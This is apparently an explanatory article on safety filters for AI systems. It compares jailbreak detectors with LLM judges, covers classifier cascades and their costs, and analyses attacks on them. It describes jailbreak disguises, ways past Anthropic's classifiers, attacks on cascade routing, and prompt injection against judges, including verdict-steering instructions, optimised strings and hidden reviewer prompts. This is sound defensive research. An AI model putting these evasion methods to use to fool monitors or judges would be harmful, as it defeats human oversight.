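When the researchers disguised the requests, the judges outperformed five small detectors built to spot jailbreaks or prompt injection. The researchers also disguised harmless prompts in the same ways. The median false-positive rate on these prompts was 50.4% for the detectors and 14.2% for the judges. The judges also had the higher median detection rate on three of the four jailbreak datasets.

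Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, had the highest detection rate at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, so its flags are very weak evidence that a prompt is dangerous. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, caught 90.5% of the dangerous prompts and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones. It took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost $1.05 per thousand prompts. Another judge, gpt-oss-120b, caught 88.2% and flagged 14.7% of the harmless prompts. It cost 14 cents per thousand prompts but took 2.46 seconds for each. At the median, the detectors were 37 times as fast as the judges.

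Results for the in-house jailbreaks show what the detectors were reacting to. The figures are medians for the five detectors and 14 judges.

| Disguise | Detection, detectors | Detection, judges | False positives, detectors | False positives, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 54.7% | 91.4% | 43.0% | 2.1% |
| Less common language | 16.6% | 80.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Fake code or settings file | 89.4% | 96.2% | 82.0% | 43.5% |
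| Text drawn in characters | 43.1% | 10.1% | 44.0% | 0.5% |
| Broken-up words | 38.4% | 91.0% | 51.0% | 0.5% |
| Added nonsense text | 10.3% | 90.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Role play, false authority and similar | 70.5% | 85.9% | 70.0% | 16.8% |
| Harmless questions first | 5.6% | 91.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Harmless questions all around | 6.5% | 89.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

When the words in a request were broken up, the detectors flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones, evidently because of the odd spelling. When requests used role play, the detectors flagged about 70% of both the harmful and the harmless ones. They flagged almost nothing when the disguise looked like ordinary text, such as a harmful question placed among harmless ones.

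Appearances also misled the judges. They flagged 43.5% of harmless requests inside a fake code or settings file, a disguise that can include commands to ignore safety training. GPT-5-mini flagged only 1% of these harmless requests and still caught 92.9% of the harmful ones, so the problem is avoidable.

Most systems failed to detect jailbreaks drawn in characters, where punctuation marks and letters form the shapes of larger letters. The median detection rate across all 19 systems was 11.6%, and 17 of them caught less than half. The other two, PIGuard and LLM Guard, also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless drawings. How much this matters depends on whether the model behind the filter can read the drawing, because otherwise it can't answer the question in it. If it can, a check on the answer may still catch the harm. Waibl and colleagues didn't test whether any of their jailbreaks would get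 a harmful answer.

The judge models' advantage on false alarms depends partly on the labels. The detectors are meant to spot attempted attacks, but the benchmark labels prompts by whether the underlying request is harmful. Some operators would want to know about a user who tells a model to ignore its safety training, even if the question that follows is about gardening. They would count many of the detectors' false alarms as correct flags.

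For an operator who cares only about harm, the number of these false alarms depends on how often harmless messages look like jailbreaks. If 1,000 of every million messages are harmless but look like jailbreaks, a 50.4% rate means 504 false alarms and a 14.2% rate means 142. These rates are rough, because all 836 harmless prompts in BET contain the same sentence and the researchers ran the jailbreak tests only once.

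The detectors had a higher median detection rate than the judges only on the In-the-Wild dataset, 91.8% compared with 73.1%. Detector developers may have trained on similar public collections. The dataset also has no harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

A more serious gap is that BELLS-O didn't run guard models such as Qwen3Guard on jailbreaks, so it can't show that judges beat good guard models on disguised requests. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) offers some evidence. In its test, the smallest Qwen3Guard caught 54.1% of attacks, and 53.8% of its flags were correct. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a cheap general-purpose model with a detailed prompt about types of attack, caught 86.8%, and 82.1% of its flags were correct. gpt-oss-safeguard caught fewer attacks than Gemini, 73.6%, but more of its flags were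 correct, 88.6%. The paper contributed the prompt for the general models, so they may have had more careful tuning than the other models.

The jailbreaks in BELLS-O are also easier than those a determined attacker would use. Each disguise follows a fixed pattern, and nobody adjusted it after seeing which versions a judge had caught. The benchmark doesn't include attacks spread over several messages, AI agents or live traffic. GPT-5.2 scored 90.5% against known tricks, and small classifiers can fail badly on unfamiliar ones.

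### Prompt injection and the question a judge is asked

On prompt injection, by contrast, fast filters did better than the judges. PIGuard, a small open detector, caught 92.1% of injected instructions and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% but flagged 14.4% of harmless texts. The best judge, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2% of injected instructions.

Most of the gap comes from one dataset, deepset, where PIGuard caught 85.2% and GPT-5.2 caught 36.5%. On Malignant, PIGuard caught 99.0% and GPT-5.2 caught 96.0%. Many of deepset's injections are trivial requests, but the judges were told to say whether the text was harmful. A judge that follows this instruction and answers "no" to a harmless injected command is therefore counted as missing it.

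The detectors beat the judges on this test, after losing to them on jailbreaks. The labels here depend on whether the text contains instructions aimed at the model, which is close to what the detectors were built to spot, whereas the jailbreak labels depended on harm, which the judges had been asked about. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that instructing the judges about injection might narrow the gap, but they didn't test this. Until someone does, the result is a good reason to use PIGuard for this job, since it is also fast and cheap to run, but weak evidence that judges can't recognise an injection. The test also doesn't measure whether judges obey injections.

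### What a larger or newer judge adds

Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models on the jailbreak datasets and found that, in most of them, the more capable judge did not catch more. The changes are in percentage points.

| Larger or newer model | Compared with | Change in detection | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.0 | −11.0 |
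| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | −4.1 | −3.4 |
| Ministral 14B | Ministral 3B | −6.3 | −19.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | −7.0 | −10.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Ministral 14B | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +18.5 | +3.6 |

The larger model raised fewer false alarms in five of the six pairs. Detection rose clearly only for gpt-oss-120b, and part of that gain comes from leaving out the smaller model's refusals. Counting refusals as flags reduces the gain to 11.1 points. *AgentTrust* reports the same pattern for agents' actions. Even a small judge caught about as much as a large one, and the large one mainly raised fewer false alarms.

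When harm is rare, precision is roughly proportional to the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. That ratio was 2.5 for Ministral 3B and 7.0 for Ministral 14B, so on such traffic a flag from the larger model would be almost three times as likely to be correct.

It's less clear that the larger models are better at telling harmful from harmless. In three of the pairs, both the detection rate and the false-positive rate fell, which would also happen if the newer model flagged less of everything. Raising the threshold has the same effect on any judge that gives a score. These judges answered only 1 or 0, so the researchers couldn't compare detection at equal false-positive rates.

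Claude's false-positive rates also include blocks by the safety classifiers that Anthropic runs in front of its models, because Waibl and colleagues counted each block as a "harmful" verdict. Without those blocks, the rate drops from 14.4% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 25.6% to 14.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model still has the lower rate, but most of its false alarms came from the classifiers.

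The test may also have understated what the larger models can do, because Waibl and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum to avoid making the judges even slower and more expensive. A few hundred tokens of reasoning might help with tasks such as decoding a disguised request.

### Reading the question and the answer together

A checker can also improve by seeing more of the exchange. Anthropic's older safeguard against weapons requests used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read only the model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around it. An attacker could scatter a request through a long, harmless document, so that it became recognisable only when the model put the pieces together. They could also have the model answer in metaphors and code words that made sense only alongside the request.

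Scattering requests and disguising answers both make the model less useful to the attacker. Under two attacks that combined these tricks, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It reads the request, then checks the answer alongside it in batches of tokens as the model writes. They used the same kind of classifier that had been reading requests, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and showed it the answers as well, without training it specially for this.

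Testers then tried to break both systems. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, or about 1.9 and 0.9 per 100,000. The new system used 50% more compute, but it refused only 0.038% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.073% for the old one.

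Fifteen vulnerabilities are few for a comparison. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, the new one would still have had two or fewer of the fifteen about a quarter of the time, given its smaller share of the queries. Testers also took longer to find a jailbreak that worked on every question against the new system, which suggests it was harder to break, but they succeeded only once. A later version that also read both sides together had 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as the new system. Luck is therefore a less likely explanation for the new system's low rate, although the later version also used newer models.

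The gain seems to have come mainly from letting the classifier see both halves of the exchange. Its training data and method were the same as before, and the attacks it was meant to stop only make sense when both halves are read together. But the experiment also changed two other things. The old answer classifier was a smaller model, so a stronger model was now checking the answers, which accounts for the extra 50% of compute. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this difference matters little, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers.

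An exchange classifier has no written policy in its prompt, and Anthropic trained it for one subject, so it is not a judge in the sense used here. Whether a model can read an answer in the light of its question therefore depends on what the operator gives it, whether it is a fast filter or a judge. A judge that receives only the answer will have the same trouble with food flavourings as the classifier it replaced.

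## Running a fast filter before a judge: cost, delay and missed cases

In a cascade, a fast filter scores every request and sends those above a threshold to the judge, which decides whether to block them. The rest go through without reaching the judge, so it cannot catch any harmful requests the filter missed.

Suppose a filter call costs c₁, a judge call costs c₂, and the filter escalates a share e of all traffic. The average cost per request is

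c₁ + e·c₂.

The escalation rate follows from the base rate b, the filter's detection rate d₁ and its false-positive rate f₁:

e = b·d₁ + (1 − b)·f₁.

When harm is rare, e is almost equal to f₁, so the operator spends nearly all of the judge's budget on harmless requests.

If the system blocks a request only when both stages flag it, their rates multiply:

detection rate = d₁·d₂, false-positive rate = f₁·f₂.

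Here d₂ and f₂ are the judge's rates on the requests it receives, which can differ from its rates on all traffic.

If a loosely set filter with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate screens 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, it escalates 95 harmful and 49,995 harmless requests to the judge, or 50,090 in total. If the judge keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, the system blocks about 90 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. At $0.00001 per filter call and $0.001 per judge call, the filter costs $10 and the judge about $50. Judging every request would cost $1,000.

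The table compares this cascade with other ways of using the same two checkers. It assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all traffic and that the two checkers' errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Harmful blocked, of 100 | Harmless blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 95 | 49,995 | $10 |
| Judge alone | 95 | 9,999 | $1,000 |
| Filter, then judge | 90 | 500 | $60 |
| Both on all traffic, block if either flags | almost 100 | 59,494 | $1,010 |

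The cascade has by far the fewest false alarms, but it also catches the fewest harmful requests. It misses about ten, because the filter passes five and the judge releases about five more. The judge releases 49,495 harmless requests and 4.75 harmful ones, so by the blocking rule it is still worth having unless a miss is more than about 10,400 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Recovering what the filter passes

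A better judge cannot catch harmful requests that the filter never sends it, so even a perfect judge in this cascade would miss five.

The judge can raise detection indirectly by letting the operator set a looser threshold for the filter. Suppose the operator can accept 500 false alarms per million requests. A filter alone could flag no more than 0.05% of harmless requests, and at that threshold it would probably miss many attacks. With a judge that removes 99 in 100 false flags, the filter can flag 5% of them and stay within the same limit. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* makes this point about the company's cascade, where a false flag from the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

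Running the judge on all traffic, in parallel with the filter, recovers the cases the filter misses. But it incurs the judge's full cost, and the false alarms of both checkers add up, as the last row of the table shows. This arrangement makes sense only when both have very low false-positive rates, as the best guard model and judge did on the plainly worded requests in BELLS-O.

A cheaper option is to judge a random sample of the passed traffic. In the example, a 1% sample takes about 9,500 judge calls and costs $9.50. On average, it would include 0.05 of the five missed requests, and the judge would raise 95 false alarms. Sampling at this rate will hardly ever stop an attack, but it can show that the filter has started to miss a whole class of requests, if that class is large enough to be noticeable among the false alarms.

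The multiplication also assumes that the judge's errors on harmless requests are independent of the filter's. A judge that flags 1% of all harmless traffic would raise 9,999 false alarms on its own. If its errors are independent of the filter's, 500 of those remain after both stages. If the filter also flags every harmless request that the judge wrongly flags, all 9,999 remain, and the judge's false-positive rate on escalated requests is 20%. A medical question that mentions a lethal dose could easily trigger both. The operator therefore has to measure f₂ on requests that the filter has escalated.

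### What cascades save in practice

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built against weapons requests, the first-stage classifier was about a third the size of the second, used about a third of the compute, and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per request, the formula gives an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units for the cascade. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, matching the share the paper reports. Even if the first stage escalated nothing, it would still use 0.33 units, so large further savings required a first stage that used less compute.

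The production version uses a probe as its first stage, which brings c₁ close to zero, so the cascade costs about e·c₂. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5%, so the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. The paper reports the same saving.

| System | Compute, oldest system = 100 | Share of live queries refused |
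|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production version needs about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a factor of about three comes from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software rather than from the cascade. Anthropic estimates that the system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of these classifiers.

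The system refused about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all queries, so it includes any correct refusals. The 0.05% is slightly higher than the earlier cascade's rate, although that cascade protected a different model.

The saving did not visibly weaken the protection. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production version, compared with five in 569,000 on the earlier cascade. If the two were equally hard to break, the production version would do at least this well about half the time by chance, so the test isn't evidence of an improvement.

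*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared several first stages for detecting requests about biological weapons, each followed by a classifier as large as the protected model. The best first stages cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

One good first stage was a probe that scores each token and keeps a running average, weighting the newest token's score and the previous average equally. The prompt's score is the highest value this average reaches. A probe that averages all tokens equally did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a dangerous sentence has little effect on the average of a long text. Another good first stage reused the protected model's computation up to the last layer and ran a retrained copy of that layer.

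In tests by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the retrained layer generally did better than the probe, but the probe did better when the total budget was below 5% of the cost of running the large model on all traffic. They keep their real costs confidential, but use illustrative figures of 0.1% of the large model's cost for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer. With a 5% budget, the probe leaves enough to send 4.9% of traffic to the large model, and the retrained layer only 0.75%.

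Some of these cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different errors. At a low threshold, the probe passes many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged, but few harmful ones that the classifier would have caught. They did not test attackers who look for prompts that the probe passes, but they warn that the advantage may disappear in that case.

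### Two thresholds, or a filter for topics

A filter can also make some of the blocking decisions itself. Kramár and colleagues give their probe for cyberattack requests two thresholds. A prompt below the lower one passes, the system blocks a prompt above the upper one immediately, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges those in between. If d_high is the share of harmful prompts above the upper threshold and d_mid the share between the two, then

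detection rate = d_high + d_mid·d₂.

The upper threshold lets the probe stop attacks that the judge would have released. Prompts below the lower threshold are still lost.

On a weighted average of error rates, Flash alone scored 2.04% and the chosen probe alone scored 2.64%. A cascade that ran the probe first and sent about 8% of prompts on to Flash had a lower error than either, but sending many more raised the error again. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the cascade may be no better than Flash alone. It would still be useful, because running Flash on about 8% of prompts costs less than running it on all of them.

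Kramár and colleagues say the cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to judge, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The one-fiftieth figure must therefore come from a setting that sends Flash fewer prompts, or mainly short ones. Some test prompts contain more than 900,000 tokens, so the choice of which prompts to send greatly affects the cost.

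OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, not whether it shows signs of harm. Conversations on these subjects go to a safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which assigns the model's answer to a category in a list of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. In March 2026, OpenAI described the same arrangement for cybersecurity in GPT-5.4 Thinking. For Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's activations, and a flag from any first-stage classifier sends the conversation to the safety reasoner.

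Recognising a conversation's subject is easier than recognising bad intent, and an attacker has to hide the subject to avoid the second stage. But when the first stage escalates conversations by subject, the escalation rate can't fall much below that subject's share of traffic. A biology student's homework goes to the judge every time, and on a coding service much ordinary work may touch on security. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this approach with their own first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts.

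According to OpenAI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra with its protections in place refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1%. These figures include requests that Astra refused without the monitor's intervention, so they don't show how much the monitor contributed.

### Delay

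A cascade's average delay follows the same formula as its cost. In BELLS-O, a guard model took 0.13 seconds to check an answer and GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds. With an escalation rate of 5%, the average delay would be 0.13 + 0.05 × 1.12, or about 0.19 seconds.

The 0.19-second delay is an average. 95% of users wait 0.13 seconds, and the other 5% wait 1.25 seconds, longer than they would if the judge read every request. In the worked example, 49,995 of the 50,090 people who wait for the judge have asked for something harmless. A reasoning judge would make them wait even longer. An operator who promises a maximum delay has to plan for the requests that go to the judge, including the queue that forms when many arrive together.

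The delay users notice depends on when the check runs. The safest method is to hold the answer or action until the verdict arrives. A check that only concerns the user's request can run while the protected model reads the same text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a small classifier running in parallel does not have to delay the first word of the answer. The second stage adds delay only for the few prompts that reach it.

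Checking an answer as the model writes it removes most of the delay. A probe can score each token as the protected model produces it, whereas a separate classifier is always at least one step behind. If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user keeps any text already shown. Stopping partway may still be early enough if the answer becomes dangerous only in its last steps.

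These running checks are harder to train because the probe has to score an answer before it is finished. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Training data labels each answer as a whole, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared paragraph. An oversensitive probe also has hundreds of chances to stop a long answer by mistake.

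Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two ways. In training they average the probe's logits over the last 16 tokens, which keeps one odd word from triggering a flag. They then weight the training error at each token t by

w_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s),

where z_t is the averaged logit at that token and the sum covers all scored tokens s in the answer. A token with a logit of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a logit of −3. The probe therefore pays almost no penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, and a heavy one for being confident of harm in a harmless answer. Dropping either step let more attacks through.

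OpenAI's method falls between holding back the whole answer and letting it run uninterrupted. In some higher-risk uses of Astra, a suspicious pattern in the activations makes the system pause the text on the user's screen. A second check then determines whether the answer continues or stops. Most users never see a pause, and a false alarm causes only a short wait.

Checking afterwards adds no delay. OpenAI's monitor for misbehaving agents reads Astra's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot stop the agent automatically. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also used later reviews to restrict or ban accounts.

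A late check can't restore a deleted file, but it is more useful against harm that takes many steps. OpenAI reasons that an attacker seeking biological weapons would probably need repeated, tailored help, so one harmful answer that gets through matters less than a series of them. If that is right, closing an account after the third suspicious conversation can still prevent the harm. The argument is weaker for attacks on computer systems, where a single working exploit may be enough.

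### Setting the thresholds

A cascade has at least two thresholds, and the operator has to choose them together. A sensible approach is to decide first how many false alarms are acceptable and how many judge calls the service can pay for. The operator can then set the filter to send the judge as many cases as the budget allows, and set the judge's threshold to keep false alarms within the acceptable number.

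For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks their testers had collected, which led to the 10% escalation rate. They set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when used alone. The cascade refuses a conversation only if both stages flag it, so its refusal rate on those same conversations can't exceed 0.1%.

Kramár and colleagues set their probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false positives on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50 and misses a weight of 5. With these weights, a miss counts as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm if the base rate is one in 10,000, and about 10,000 times as bad if it is one in 100,000. An operator who copies the weights without checking the base rate may be making a different trade-off from the one they intended.

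Once the thresholds are set, someone has to show that the false-positive rate is as low as claimed. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent harmless cases is (1 − f)^n. To rule out a rate of f or higher with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f.

The operator needs 5,990 harmless cases without a single flag to show that the rate is below 0.05%. If one case is flagged, the operator needs about 9,500. A good system can easily fail the smaller test. If its true rate is 0.025%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing.

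This test is cheap to run in a cascade. A filter that flags 5% of harmless requests will send about 300 of the 6,000 to the judge, so at the example's prices the whole test costs about 36 cents. Finding 6,000 suitable cases is harder. They have to come from the traffic the system will screen, and someone has to confirm that they are harmless. They also have to vary, because 6,000 versions of one sentence would test little beyond that sentence.

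Even a well-tested threshold can produce more false alarms when the traffic changes, as happened with the monitors described earlier. In a cascade, this raises the cost and the delay before users see more refusals. If the example's escalation rate tripled to 15%, the cost would rise from $60 to $160 per million requests, and three times as many people would wait for the judge.

### How cascades break

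A cascade that escalates only uncertain cases can catch the filter's mistakes only when the filter is uncertain about them. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a cascade called GuardChain. Its first stage checks prompts for suspicious patterns, and its second is a small classifier that relies mainly on which words a prompt contains. If the classifier's score is between 0.35 and 0.65, the prompt goes to a third stage, a language model with 130 million parameters, which is far smaller than a typical judge but processes the words in context.

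The researchers trained the classifier on attacks from four public collections and tested it on 3,196 attacks from five others. The new attacks used different wording, and words missing from the training data had almost no weight in the score. The classifier usually scored the new attacks as harmless with high confidence.

Majhi and colleagues report that 2,307 of the attacks (72.2%) received a confident "harmless" score and never reached the third stage. They also report that the third stage caught 397 of these attacks. The two statements conflict, because the third stage could not catch attacks it never received. The cascade's overall score fits the second statement, which implies that about 1,910 attacks (60%) got through and that the cascade caught about 40%.

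The third stage caught 97.5% of the attacks when it read every prompt, so nearly all of the 1,910 probably never reached it. However, a model that flags prompts readily will catch most attacks, and the published precision implies that the third stage also flagged about 40 of the harmless prompts. The test set contained only 100 harmless prompts, and the other 97% were attacks.

Widening the range of scores that count as uncertain, which was originally 0.45 to 0.55, raised the cascade's F1 from 0.478 to 0.573. Prompts that score close to zero still won't reach the judge unless the range is so wide that nearly every prompt does.

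The savings were also modest. Majhi and colleagues calculate that the cascade cost $3.58 per million requests on the unfamiliar attacks, compared with $6.80 for running the third stage on everything. They count only the cost of the stage that decided each prompt, but an escalated prompt has already used the second stage. Including that cost, c₁ + e·c₂ gives about $4.15. The cascade was slower too, averaging 43 milliseconds compared with 24, because the word-based classifier took longer than the language model whose use it was meant to reduce.

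An early stage that can block prompts on its own can also add errors that later stages cannot correct. On attacks resembling its training data, the word-based classifier alone had an F1 of 0.968. With the pattern-matching stage in front, this fell to 0.909, and the third stage raised it only to 0.911. The pattern-matching stage made the final decision on about 18% of the prompts.

Probes use more than individual words, so GuardChain's 60% does not predict their performance, but they can still fail badly on unfamiliar material. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts and then tested them on attacks hidden in very long ones. The simplest probe, which averages over all tokens, missed 99% of these attacks. In a cascade, it would have let almost all of them through without sending them to the judge. The probe they chose takes the highest average over any window of ten tokens,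 and it missed only 3%.

None of these failures involved a deliberate attack on the filter. An attacker who knows about the cascade has a reason to target the first stage, because it is the weaker model and the second stage never checks prompts that the first labels "harmless". Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a small loss of quality in the first stage could help an attacker considerably if it makes prompts that fool that stage easier to find.

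Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, studied attacks on the routing between models. Their attacker can change only the input text, and tries either to keep a request with the weaker model or to send easy requests to the expensive one. The second attack wastes money and slows the service for everyone. Across 33 cascades, the attacks reduced accuracy by up to 84.6%, raised the normalised token cost by up to 148.9% and lengthened running time by up to 108.9%. They also raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 81.4%.

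These are the largest effects in each category, and most of the tests used cascades that answer questions, where a small model tries first and a larger one takes over if needed. A misrouted question in such a cascade gets a worse answer. In a safety cascade, a harmful request that avoids escalation never reaches the judge, so the same weakness could do more damage. We don't know how easily the attacks transfer to safety cascades, because a filter that screens for harm makes a different decision from a module that rates the quality of an answer.

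Forced escalation applies more directly to moderation. In the worked example, 100,000 extra requests that all reach the judge would cost about $101, more than the $60 for the million ordinary ones. They would also lengthen the queue. The operator would then have to choose between making everyone wait, refusing escalated requests without reading them, and letting them through on the filter's score alone, which removes the judge during an attack.

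## How the judged text can change the verdict

A harmful text that reaches the judge can still get through if something in it changes the verdict. One reason is that the judge receives its instructions and the content as a single stream of tokens. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the task of a judge that picks the best of several answers as

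verdict = E(h ⊕ q ⊕ r₁ ⊕ … ⊕ rₙ ⊕ t),

where h and t are the operator's opening and closing instructions, q is the question, r₁ to rₙ are the answers, and ⊕ means joining two pieces of text end to end. The operator writes h and t, and strangers write the answers, but the model E gets one long string. Headings between the parts help it work out which is which, but they are only more tokens. A judge that screens requests has the same problem, with the policy in place of h and the request in place of the answers. Training a model to give the system message priority makes it less likely to obey an instruction in the content, but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

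The other reason is that a judge learns from examples in which surface features correlate with safety or quality. Suppose 80% of the safe answers in its training data open with an apology, because they are refusals, and only 5% of the unsafe ones do. An apology raises the odds that an answer is safe by a factor of 0.80/0.05 = 16. Relying on this cue works well until someone puts an apology in front of an answer that gives dangerous instructions. Adding the apology takes almost no effort and leaves the rest of the answer just as harmful.

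Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, distinguish people who write the judged content from people who can alter the judge's prompt. On an AI service, the content may come from a user, from the owner of a web page that an agent reads, or from the protected model when a jailbreak shapes its answer. Changing the judge's prompt usually requires access to the operator's systems, but it is more effective. In their tests, a plain instruction to give a certain score succeeded 58.7% of the time through the judge's prompt and 42.3% through the content.

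Tampering with the judge's rules can also be hard to notice. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack by Ding and colleagues (2026) that reworded a judge's grading rules. It cut the judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, yet the judge still did well on the benchmark meant to validate it. A content author can change only the text being judged, not the grading rules.

### Instructions addressed to the judge

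The simplest attack is to tell the judge which verdict to give. Maloyan and Namiot tried this on five models and four grading tasks (ordinary answers, search results, chatbot comparisons and code), with 50 items per task. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. They also tested an adaptive version, in which software repeatedly revised the attack text based on the judge's responses.

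| Judge | Plain instruction: success | Plain instruction: verdict changed | Adaptive attack: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 29.1% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 41.2% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 18.5% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 16.9% | 42.9% |

The plain instruction worked about half as often on the two large commercial models as on the open ones. With 200 trials per judge, sampling error is six or seven percentage points either way, which is more than the three to five the paper states but too little to explain the gap.

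The success rates in the table probably overstate what a content author can achieve, because they seem to include attackers who can alter the prompt. Averaged over the five judges, the plain instruction worked 49.3% of the time, about midway between the 42.3% for content authors and the 58.7% for people who can alter the prompt.

For a gate, a changed verdict matters most, because a harmful request whose danger score drops from 9 to 7 is still blocked if the threshold is 5. The paper doesn't make clear whether its "verdict changed" figures are shares of all attacks or only of successful ones. If they are shares of successful attacks, the plain instruction reversed only about 5% of Claude 3 Opus's verdicts (16.9% of 29.8%).

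A second experiment, in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025), gave results near that lower figure. A plain instruction reversed 5.1% of one small judge's verdicts and 5.4% of another's. Across two papers that share two authors, the measured success rate of this attack ranges from about 5% to 67%. The rate depends on the judge, the task, the wording and what counts as success, so a single percentage for "prompt injection against judges" means very little.

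All of these judges graded quality. A judge that looks for danger may treat an instruction in the content as a warning sign, which may be why the judges in BELLS-O flagged so many harmless requests inside fake settings files. An attempt to steer a safety judge can therefore make it more likely to flag the content, especially if the policy lists such attempts as violations.

People also use this attack outside the laboratory. In a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, contestants wrote short essays meant to make several AI judges disagree about the score. Maloyan and Namiot studied the top entries and found that nearly all the effective ones contained a direct instruction to give a particular score.

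Some researchers have tried the same thing on AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their manuscripts, for example in white text on a white background. A human reader sees an empty space, but software that extracts the text passes the instructions to the model with the rest of the paper. Researchers can also test the wording beforehand on the chatbots that a reviewer is likely to use.

### Optimised strings

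An attacker can also use software to search for a string of tokens that pushes the judge towards the desired verdict. The string often looks like nonsense to a person. The search is easiest when the attacker has a copy of the judge model and can compute how each change to the string would affect the verdict.

JudgeDeceiver, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, was the first attack of this kind aimed at judges. In their experiments, the attacker knew the question, the judge's instructions and the model, but not the competing answers, their number, or where the attacker's own answer would appear in the prompt. JudgeDeceiver therefore generated stand-in competing answers and searched for a string that would make the attacker's answer beat many of them in any position. It also tried to keep the string close to natural language to make it harder to detect.

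With Mistral-7B as the judge, the attacked answer won 90.8% of the time on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of open-ended questions. The attack worked even though the judge's prompt repeated its instructions after the answers, a common precaution. Al Masoud and colleagues report average success of between 89% and 99% across four open models and two benchmarks, while the best handwritten instruction peaked at about 40%. Strings made for Llama 3 8B also worked 79% of the time on GPT-4 and 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet, so having a copy of the target model helped but was not essential.

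Maloyan and colleagues got much lower rates in 2025 with two judges of 3 billion parameters each. They also added text to one answer in each pair of MT-Bench answers. One version of the attack targeted only the verdict, by widening the gap between the judge's probability of choosing the attacked answer and its probability of choosing the other. Another also targeted the judge's written justification, by making words of praise more likely and words of criticism less likely. The table shows how often each kind of added text reversed the verdict.

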